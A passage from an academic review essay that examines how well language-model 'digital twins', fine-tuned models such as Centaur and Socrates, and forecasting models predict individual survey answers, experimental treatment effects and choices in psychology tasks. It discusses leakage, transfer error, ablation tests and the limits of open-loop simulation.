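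The records may have contained too little about the new questions. To test this, the researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records and other participants' answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 participants in the training data. The twins, which had none of those answers, did about as well as this model did when trained on 180 participants.

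It is also possible that people's answers are mostly noise. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency to answer high or low + the person's own view on that question + noise

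Leaving the average aside, stable views on particular questions made up 54.8% of the variation between people, noise 38.8%, and general tendencies 6.4%. There was plenty to predict, but the twins recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

The little that the twins recovered was specific to the individual. In the 19-study data, their predictions explained 4.4% of the variation between people. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants, they never explained more than 0.04%. In both cases that Ahn and colleagues could compare, twins fine-tuned on human answers recovered less of the question-specific part than the original models did, although in one case the spread of their answers became much closer to that of real human answers.

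A response table can beat twins like these on the usual score. Ahn and colleagues predicted each answer with the average of other participants' answers to the same question. This was more accurate than the language model in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the average requires other people's answers to the question, which the language models usually didn't have. Still, the result undermines a popular way of reporting success. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities* that researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers some weeks later. The table of averages reaches 92.6% on that measure, so the 89% reached by the Twin-2K-500 twins is less impressive than it sounds.

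The same problem appears with experimental effects. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 classic experiments on the Twin-2K-500 participants. In the experiment on framing, where the same choice appears as a gain or a loss, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 in people). But the correlation between twins and people within each condition was 0.003, so the twins did not predict who would respond more strongly than others. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In another experiment, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong but had the highest individual correlation, 0.26. Reproducing an average effect is therefore poor evidence that twins can predict differences between individuals, and vice versa.

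### Where person-specific prediction works

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has the most favourable results. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and a model given only demographic facts was right 60.4% of the time. A model given both the interviews and the surveys was right 72.8% of the time, not far from the 79.5% of answers that participants themselves repeated two weeks later.

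Most of this gain depends on knowing the individual. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics. But the interviews did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the full record and 0.27 with demographics alone.

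These results are probably mixed because evidence about a person helps predict answers to closely related questions, but is much less useful for others. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions helps predict their confidence in the courts, but hardly helps predict how much money they would give a stranger in a game. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference within a single data set. The twins recovered a fair amount of people's individual views on ten questions about government policy and almost none on 29 other questions, though individual views were about equally stable across both sets of questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that a selection of facts relevant to personality predicted personality answers nearly as well as everything on record. Cross-Centaur's gains also did not extend beyond each task family.

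There is less evidence on different populations. Zhang and Ma used surveys from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and told the models the date or what was happening at the time. This made little difference to accuracy, which may mean the models ignored the information or that these answers depended little on the date. Wang and colleagues took corrections for the twins' errors from one sample and applied them to another, but had no human answers from the second sample to check the result against.

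A response table passes the test on new people from the same population, and it predicts answers to attitude questions at least as well as many language models do. A population-level predictor can also pass on a different population if its inputs capture whatever makes the populations differ, and sometimes a table with the right rows can too. Neither can pass the person-specific test, because both give the same forecast for any two people with the same inputs. That test requires information about the individual, though a count of what the person did last time may be enough. Such counts are no longer enough when the evidence comes from one kind of situation and the prediction concerns another. In those cases, the systems tested so far have succeeded only when the two situations were fairly similar.

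## Predicting reactions to situations the system has never seen

Similarity between situations is a matter of degree, so a test on new situations needs some way to describe how new they are. Most published tests fit one of four grades of novelty, which the clinic can illustrate:

1. A new wording. The clinic rephrases message B but keeps its appeal to other patients' waiting times.
2. A new condition in a known study. The clinic adds a message that offers a free taxi, and counts responses from the same patients as before.
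3. A new study on a known theme. A health service in another country tries paying people to get vaccinated.
4. A new domain. A charity asks for blood donations, or a psychologist asks people to choose between lotteries, and the training data contain nothing of the kind.

The headline predictors worked somewhere between the first two grades, since every test concerned clicks at the same publisher.

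### Distance from the training data, and leakage

A study can be missing from the training data while a near copy of it is there, so calling a study "unseen" means little without a measure of how far it is from the data. One possible measure is the distance between text embeddings. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to choose prompt examples by finding the known question closest to each new one. But similar wording does not guarantee similar reactions. People can react differently to a lottery for $10 and a lottery for $10 million, though the descriptions differ by only one word. A guilt appeal about dental appointments may also work in the same way as one about vaccination, even if the two share few words.

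Leakage, where the answers to a test appear in the training data, is a separate problem. It is a constant risk with language models because they train on much of the public web. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated effects agreed with the human ones in all three experiments when participants decided alone, and had the same direction in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. But the human results were published in 2022, well before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model's training data may have included them.

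The usual precaution is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training data end. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, argue that nobody can guarantee that no part of a test set made from existing data was in a model's training data, even if the model's weights are public.

Leaked results do not always help a model, though. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Swedish trial that paid people to get a COVID-19 vaccination. Among the participants set aside for testing, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, but this success is hard to interpret because 4.2 is exactly the trial's published estimate and may well have leaked. OLMo 2, an open model, did not reproduce the trial's results even though its training data demonstrably include the trial, which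 makes its failure more telling.

The strictest standard comes from the psychology of memory. Popov's *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory* proposes a Principle of Completeness, under which a theory of memory is convincing only if it makes precise predictions for individual people in any possible new memory task. Theorists may not refit the theory's parameters to the new task. At most, they may estimate each person's parameters beforehand from a separate, standard set of tests. Popov's ideal is Newton's law of gravitation, which the mathematician Le Verrier used to calculate the position of an unknown planet, Neptune. An astronomer then found it about one degree from the predicted position.

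Popov himself says that no theory of memory comes close to this. The principle is also too strict a test for a human model, because people would fail it and some of what they do is noise. But the ban on refitting is useful for any test, because a system refitted to a new task has in effect already seen it.

### Seventy survey experiments and GPT-4

The best-known test on new studies appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to a plan before they saw the data.

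The researchers described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, showed it the text that participants in one condition had read, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for a representative range of people and for each condition, then compared the simulated answers between conditions, as the original researchers had compared the real ones.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so leaked results are unlikely to explain it. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people asked to guess the results. Bickley points out that combining the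 two was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and the human forecasters made partly different mistakes.

However, correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4 made this kind of error, predicting effects about twice their real size. The error doesn't matter to a clinic that only wants to know which message is best, but it does matter if the clinic is deciding whether any message is worth the cost of sending.

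GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second collection, which had 15 megastudies and 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually against the same outcome. Differences in how easy topics are to influence then can't raise the correlation, which may be why the task was harder. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4.

### Newer models and later results

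Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models much newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, on a different kind of study. Economists often post a description of a planned trial in a public registry. Vivalt gave these descriptions to models without web access and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. Each result came out after the training cutoff of the model that forecast it. The full sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, and almost all the studies are randomized trials.

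The table covers the 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Vivalt expressed all effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies between people.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

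Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for the average of the other papers. The exaggeration had mostly gone too. When Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference was about 0.086 SD on average. This doesn't prove that newer models have overcome GPT-4's tendency to exaggerate, because forecasting an effect directly is a different task from simulating respondents one at a time.

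To check for leakage, Vivalt searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper that had one. Vivalt also tested whether the models recalled any results when prompted. They recalled none from the papers in the sample but some from the excluded papers, so this was a meaningful check. When Vivalt removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to half of the sample, the forecasts for the rest were still more accurate than using the average effect of the other papers as the prediction.

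These results are strong evidence of transfer to new studies, but only for population-level prediction. The models forecast differences between group averages, not any particular person's behavior. The trial descriptions, written by economists, may also have contributed some of the accuracy, since longer descriptions tended to produce better forecasts.

### Fine-tuning on past experiments

Kolluri and colleagues compared several degrees of novelty in one project. Their data set, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They fine-tuned two open models on it and named them Socrates. Given a person's demographic details, the text of an experimental condition and a question, each model predicts the person's answer.

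The main score was the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale, on average, for their distribution to match the real one. Kolluri and colleagues rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1, so if everyone answered 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicted 5 for everyone, the distance would be one-sixth, or 0.167.

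For the hardest test, they trained on 170 studies and held out the other 40. For the easier tests, they held out a quarter of the conditions or questions. The table shows the distances for the smaller model, built from Llama-3-8B.

| What was new | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | All answers equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in a known study | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| A question in a known study | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
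| A whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 65% for new conditions, 44% for new questions and 30% for new studies. These reductions are relative to the original model, which did worse than assuming that all answers are equally likely. Relative to that assumption, the reductions are 57%, 24% and 25%, so a new study looks no harder than a new question. The larger model, built from Qwen2.5-14B, did slightly better on new studies (0.151), and was 13% better than GPT-4o.

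Predictions for individuals did not improve in new studies. The larger model's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, while its distributions became more realistic. The two scores can move in opposite directions because a forecaster who predicts the average answer for everyone is rarely far off, while one who reproduces the full range of answers will often assign them to the wrong people.

The good result for new conditions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many experimental treatments change people's answers only slightly. Where this is true, a response table that repeated the answers from known conditions would fit a new condition quite well without any information about its effect. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models may capture how conditions affect answers, but they don't report how such a table would have scored.

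Batistoni and colleagues tested treatment effects separately, using field trials of COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four open models on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, so each trial was a new study on a familiar topic. For the Swedish payment, three models predicted rises of 45, 20 and 8 percentage points, and the fourth predicted a fall of 5 points. The actual effect was a rise of 4.7 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, the models' typical errors ranged from 8.0 to 19.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast that no treatment would have any effect.

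The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample, made up of a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates then became about as accurate as trials of that size could measure. The predicted effects, however, closely followed whatever the pilot happened to show. In the Swedish pilot, the payment raised vaccination by just 1.6 points, and models trained only on the pilot predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

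The Ghanaian results are stranger. The prompt named each person's village, and the models linked the pilot's effects to the names of the pilot villages instead of to the treatments. A small cash payment had raised vaccination by 22.4 points in the pilot. For people in other villages, the models predicted an effect of only 1.8 to 6.6 points, but the real effect was 13.3. In this respect the models, despite their billions of parameters, worked much like a table of responses with a row for each village.

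The study shows that a system can match response rates closely without having learned how a message changes them. Language models may still be able to predict the effects of vaccination campaigns. The models tested were older or much smaller than the ones Vivalt used, and the trials measured effects so imprecisely that a model with some skill could have looked no better than a forecast of zero.

### Transfer error and the choice between lotteries

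Economists have a sharper way to express how well a prediction method carries over. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, assume that data come from several domains, such as different groups of participants. A researcher fits a method to some domains and applies it, unchanged, to a new one. They define three measures:

- Transfer error is the average prediction error in the new domain.
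- Normalized transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the methods under comparison achieves when fitted to the new domain itself.
- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the error of the same method when fitted to the new domain.

Suppose a predictor fitted to other clinics has an error of 0.06 at a new clinic. Refitting it there would reduce the error to 0.05, and the best available method would achieve 0.04. The predictor's normalized transfer error is 0.06/0.04, or 1.5, which helps the clinic choose a method. Its transfer deterioration is 0.06/0.05, or 1.2, which shows how much the clinic would gain by collecting its own data.

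A single new domain might be unusually easy or hard, so Andrews and colleagues calculate a forecast interval for the error. They fit the method to some of the domains they already have, measure its error on each of the others, and repeat this with different choices of training domains. They pool all the errors and take, for instance, the 5th and 95th percentiles. In their application, the error in a new domain will fall between these two values with a probability of at least 81%, rather than 90%, because the number of observed domains is limited. The basic guarantee holds only if the new domain is a random draw from the same source as the old ones, which might be true of another clinic from the same country but not of a request for blood.

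They applied this to certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values as much as the lottery. For someone indifferent between $40 in cash and a coin toss for $100, it is $40. Two of the methods were economic models, including cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and overweight or underweight some probabilities. The other two were "black boxes", flexible algorithms with no economic theory built in. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

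The black boxes were slightly more accurate for most groups when the training and test data came from the same group of participants. The economic models were more reliable when trained on one group and tested on another. The interval for normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both could do almost as well as the best available method, but the random forest's worst errors were much larger than prospect theory's.

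The black boxes did worse because the lotteries were new, not because the models had learned the peculiarities of particular people. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the difference between the methods almost vanished. A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so if none of those answers was above $50, it can't predict a certainty equivalent above $50, even for a lottery with a million-dollar prize. Prospect theory has a formula that applies to any prize.

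This is some of the best evidence for the proposed line. Prospect theory is an explicit, if simple, human model, with parameters for how people value money and treat probabilities. As expected, its predictions were slightly worse than the black boxes' in familiar situations but better in unfamiliar ones. However, both black boxes learned about people only from the lottery data. Language models have other knowledge about people, and Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on a wide range of psychology experiments, is the most ambitious attempt to use it.

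### Theories written into prompts

Manning and Horton tried to get the advantages of both approaches by giving a language model a theory to apply. They illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose people with $20 give between $6 and $9. A model told to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 will match them perfectly, but that instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" might match the $20 game equally well and would also apply to the $5 game. Telling these prompts apart requires testing them on a different game, because both could match held-out players from the first one.

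Manning and Horton's main experiments began with the 11–20 game. Each of two players asks for and receives an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also receives a bonus. Someone who ignores the bonus asks for 20. A player who expects this asks for 19, a player who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote prompts that described different depths of this reasoning. They chose the mixture of prompts that brought GPT-4o's answers closest to a sample of fewer than 200 choices by real players, then tested that mixture on variants of the game. For comparison, they tried prompts with no basis in relevant theory, such as descriptions of historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these matched players' choices in one variant but failed on others.

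The researchers next invented four games with other number ranges and recruited new players. The theory-based mixture's prediction errors were 53% to 73% lower than those of GPT-4o without special instructions. In some of the games, the mixture also predicted the new players better than the most relevant published human data did.

Manning and Horton ran the largest test, which addressed both distance and leakage. They combined different ranges, bonuses and rules for allocating money to define 883,320 games, some cooperative and others zero-sum. Months after fixing the prompts, they drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Almost none of these games can have been in GPT-4o's training data, and because they were drawn at random, the average result applies to the whole set.

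In the average game, the theory-based agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions. They gave those choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard mathematical model of players who reason to different depths, and 1.38 times as much as the game's Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

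Both GPT-4o and the theory seem to have mattered. GPT-4o did much worse without the theory, so general knowledge from its training was not enough. A similar theory in mathematical form also did worse, so GPT-4o probably added something when it applied the idea to unfamiliar rules. But all the games are derived from a single game, and the agents predicted the distribution of first moves in a population, not the moves of particular players, so the result is closer to a new study on a known theme than to a new domain.

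### Learned about people or absorbed from text?

These successes may mean that the systems learned something general about people. A more sceptical interpretation is that language models absorbed published findings and folk psychology, the everyday ideas about other people's motives found in novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation. Tests on later results rule out only the simplest version of this, in which the answer was already in the model's training data. A model could still have absorbed the general finding that small payments raise vaccination a little, and so predict the results of most new payment trials roughly correctly.

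Some of the errors do look like folk psychology, because a person who knew Swedes and Ghanaians only by reputation might make them too. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. Before fine-tuning, three of the four open models that Batistoni and colleagues tested predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and altruism, but the real data showed little of this.

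*The AI interviewer* cites another suggestive result, from a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. This is what one would expect from a store of separate findings. (Interactions are also harder to detect in people, which may explain part of the gap.)

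Even if the sceptical interpretation is right, the system may still have a human model, because the definition used here doesn't depend on where a system's knowledge of people came from. Someone who had learned about jealousy only from novels, but correctly predicted that a colleague would resent a rival's promotion, would have a model of that colleague.

How the system uses what it absorbed matters more. If a language model has stored the finding that guilt appeals reduced missed appointments by seven percentage points, and repeats that number whenever a new study looks similar, it is using a response table whose rows are published studies. It is using a human model if it has instead absorbed the idea that people dislike holding others up, and works out what this implies for a message about returning library books.

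Vivalt's results are compatible with either response statistics or a human model. A natural comparison is a table of past studies that forecasts each new trial's result as the average of earlier trials with the same intervention and outcome. In an older collection of development studies, these forecasts had a median error of 0.093 SD, compared with 0.053 SD for Astra on a different set of trials. This is some evidence against the idea that Astra was only looking up averages, but the difference in trials weakens the comparison, and a table with finer categories might do better.

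A more decisive test would use experiments whose results surprised human forecasters. A system that had only absorbed common opinion should be wrong about the same experiments as the forecasters, and in the same direction. It might still have a human model, but one of people as they are commonly imagined. The gain from combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones suggests that GPT-4 and the human forecasters did not make all the same mistakes.

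For Popov, even perfect transfer would not be enough, because a good theory must also explain the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Bickley likewise warns that a system can predict people's responses without understanding them. The definition of a human model requires something inside the system, though less than a full mechanism, but Ashokkumar, Vivalt, and Manning and Horton all judged their models only by their predictions.

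## Centaur, a disputed case of broad generalization

Several research groups have done more than score Centaur's predictions. They changed what the model could read, let it act on its own earlier choices, or gave it tasks that people cannot do. Their findings conflict, mainly over whether Centaur uses the content of an experiment or only regularities in how people press buttons.

### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

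Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Topics included gambling, memory, category learning and planning. The researchers rewrote each person's whole session as text, starting with the instructions, followed by what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. They named the collection Psych-101.

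They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The model read each session in order and predicted what came next, but only its errors on the human choices counted in training, so it learned to predict participants' choices rather than the text of the instructions.

Llama's own weights stayed fixed. Next to each grid of weights, W, the researchers added two much thinner grids, L₁ and L₂, and trained only those:

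Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to a layer of the network, Y is its output, and α sets the strength of the correction. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂, each only eight numbers wide, together hold 128,000. In total, the additions increased Llama's size by 0.15%. Most of Centaur's information about people probably comes from the text Llama was originally trained on, and training on Psych-101 adapted the model to apply that information to experiments.

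### From new people to a new domain

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101, with varying degrees of novelty. They compared it with the original Llama and with models from cognitive science, each written for one kind of task. The table shows the negative log-likelihoods.

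| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the standard version, people choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then pick an alien there who may give them treasure. The new version kept the rules but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur assigned people's actual choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for the specialist model.

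The third row comes from a bandit task with three options. Psych-101 contains tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialist model did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Binz and colleagues had fitted its parameters to a two-option task and applied them unchanged, so Centaur's advantage here reflects the specialist model's poor transfer as much as Centaur's own ability to generalize.

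For the last row, people answered questions based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 includes problems about probability and causes but none about logic. Llama was presumably trained on many logic puzzles before the fine-tuning, so the domain was new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

In another test, Centaur simulated participants who had to predict choices in four economic games. Some of the choices came from people and others from an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human choices but only 35% of the artificial ones, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. This suggests that Centaur's predictions reflect expectations about people in particular. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method would probably work on any data with some statistical regularity, even if people didn't produce them. Both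 claims can be true, because Centaur can learn expectations about people from human data even if the method would also work on other data.

In the tests reported in the table, Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices from the same session. The main criticism is that a system might predict the next choice from these earlier ones without using information about the task, because people tend to repeat their choices or alternate in regular ways.

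### Taking the task away

One way to look for a shortcut is to remove information that the task requires and see whether the predictions get worse. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, did this for the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one of them, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from the points they get. Liu and Ding tried three changes:

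- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text said.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.

When given no instructions or false ones, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models did on all four tasks. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. It did worse in all of these conditions than with the full text, so it used some of what Liu and Ding had removed. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

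The test with false instructions is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the participant in the record often pressed other keys. Anyone who read an instruction to press J and then saw the participant ignore it 50 times would stop expecting J. The record also includes descriptions of the trees and the points, which may be enough to work out the task.

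The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss, because all information about trees and points had been removed. Centaur's advantage may be partly due to weak specialist models, since Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Even so, a system that beats them without any information about the task is using regularities in the choices that have little to do with gardens.

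Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion using the opposite approach. They found that Centaur could beat specialist models when given no task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

Both studies covered only a few tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader test. They did not use Centaur itself but trained smaller models on Psych-101 in nearly the same way, then removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' predictive success survived:

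R = (ln k − error with text removed) / (ln k − error with full text)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the error from giving every option the same probability. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If a model's error is 0.493 with the full text and 0.593 after a cut, R is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. An R of zero means the model does no better than guessing after the cut. The averages over eight models were as follows.

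| What the models could read | R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| The choices alone | −0.26 |

The vague wording used phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and in the last two conditions the models also got a minimal note of which keys were available. Oh and Gobet found, as Liu and Ding did, that instructions matter little. But the models depended heavily on information about what people saw and what feedback people got, and choices alone were usually useless. The two tasks in which Centaur managed with choices alone therefore look like exceptions.

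A model that has lost its information can still score zero by giving every option the same probability. The negative scores therefore mean that the models made confident mistakes, probably because they had not been trained on such odd text. Some of the drop comes from these mistakes rather than from the loss of useful information. A cleaner test would train a second model on choices alone and compare its score with the first model's.

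Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and no trial depends on another. It did change them in a task where people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. If the models simply continued a pattern of key presses, shuffling should affect both tasks similarly.

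In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not answer Live Science's questions about the criticism. Oh and Gobet's results shift some of that burden back, at least for models trained like Centaur.

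### Predicting the next choice and simulating the whole session

A system can predict each next choice well and still be unable to behave like a person when generating choices on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a very simple model that predicts people will repeat their last choice.

Suppose somebody plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%, but the rates swap after round 50. The player uses machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and uses machine 2 for the other 45. A model that always assigns a 99% chance to the player repeating their last choice will be wrong only once after the first round. Its average negative log-likelihood per choice is about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

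When the same model plays by itself, in an open-loop simulation, it picks a machine at random and then has a 1% chance of switching in each later round, whatever the machines pay. More than a third of these runs never switch. A switch is as likely in round 20 as in round 55. The model predicts the player almost perfectly, yet nothing in it corresponds to noticing a change, which is what the task is meant to measure.

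Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this kind of reversal task. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data for this task came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not people, so the test is clearer evidence of a gap between Centaur's predictions and its behaviour than of a gap between Centaur and humans.

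In the horizon task, people choose between two machines, but the experimenter dictates the first four choices. They then get either one free choice or six. With six, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can use what they learn in their remaining choices. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialist model did. But when it played the task itself, it did not try the worse-looking machine more often when it had more choices left.

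Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their simulations of the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. The averages passed an equivalence test that allowed a difference of up to 3 points, a generous margin given that the standard deviation between people was 2.90. Total points are also a coarse measure, because a player can explore at the wrong moments and still earn a typical total. But Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur chose uncertain options to gain information roughly as much as people do. The two studies are hard to reconcile on that point, and neither explains the difference.

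Binz and colleagues' simulations of the two-step task are more favourable. Some people in that task repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, others plan using their knowledge of where each spaceship tends to fly, and many do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture.

Namazova and colleagues' third task was card sorting, which was not in Psych-101. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, learn from feedback which rule applies, and have to find the new rule when it changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. It also predicted people's choices worse than a specialist model did, so it failed at transfer and not only at simulation.

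Open-loop simulation is a demanding test because errors build up. One odd choice early in a session enters the record the system uses to make its next choice, and the record soon looks unlike anything a person would produce. A system could therefore fail because of small errors that would hardly matter in one-step prediction. A simulated player that keeps losing and never changes machine still counts against the system, since a real player's losses would soon prompt a change.

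### Tasks that people would fail

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for things Centaur can do but people cannot. O'Grady (2025) describes their tests in a news article for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. The second result is less informative because a model that produces text has no reaction time comparable to a person's.

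The digits are a serious problem for the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that words can describe. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point to a likely cause in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Centaur can look up anything in its input, and nothing in its design makes earlier items fade or interfere with one another, so it has to learn from data when people forget. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but if few of them had lists far too long for anyone to remember, the training would hardly have penalized perfect memory.

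Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests. A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if it did not work as people do. A score averaged over nearly a million held-out choices is not a very severe test, because most choices in most experiments are routine. In the slot machine example, only one round in 100 shows whether the player noticed the change, and a model can get that round wrong and still score almost the same.

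Their third complaint, close to Popov's and Bickley's, is that successful prediction does not explain anything. Oh and Gobet agree that models of this kind reveal nothing about how people arrive at a choice, but this does not settle whether Centaur has a human model.

The most direct evidence about what happens inside Centaur comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used its internal activity to predict the brain activity of 94 people doing the two-step task, and the predictions were better than those made from Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this could happen simply because the model and the people were doing the same task. The result also doesn't show that Centaur uses the part of its internal activity that correlates with brain activity to predict people's behavior.

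### Later tests on new experiments

The original team has since published a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), they report that Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This strengthens the case that Centaur's training transfers to new tasks, but it does not rule out a shortcut, because habits in people's choices could also help Centaur predict them in a new experiment.

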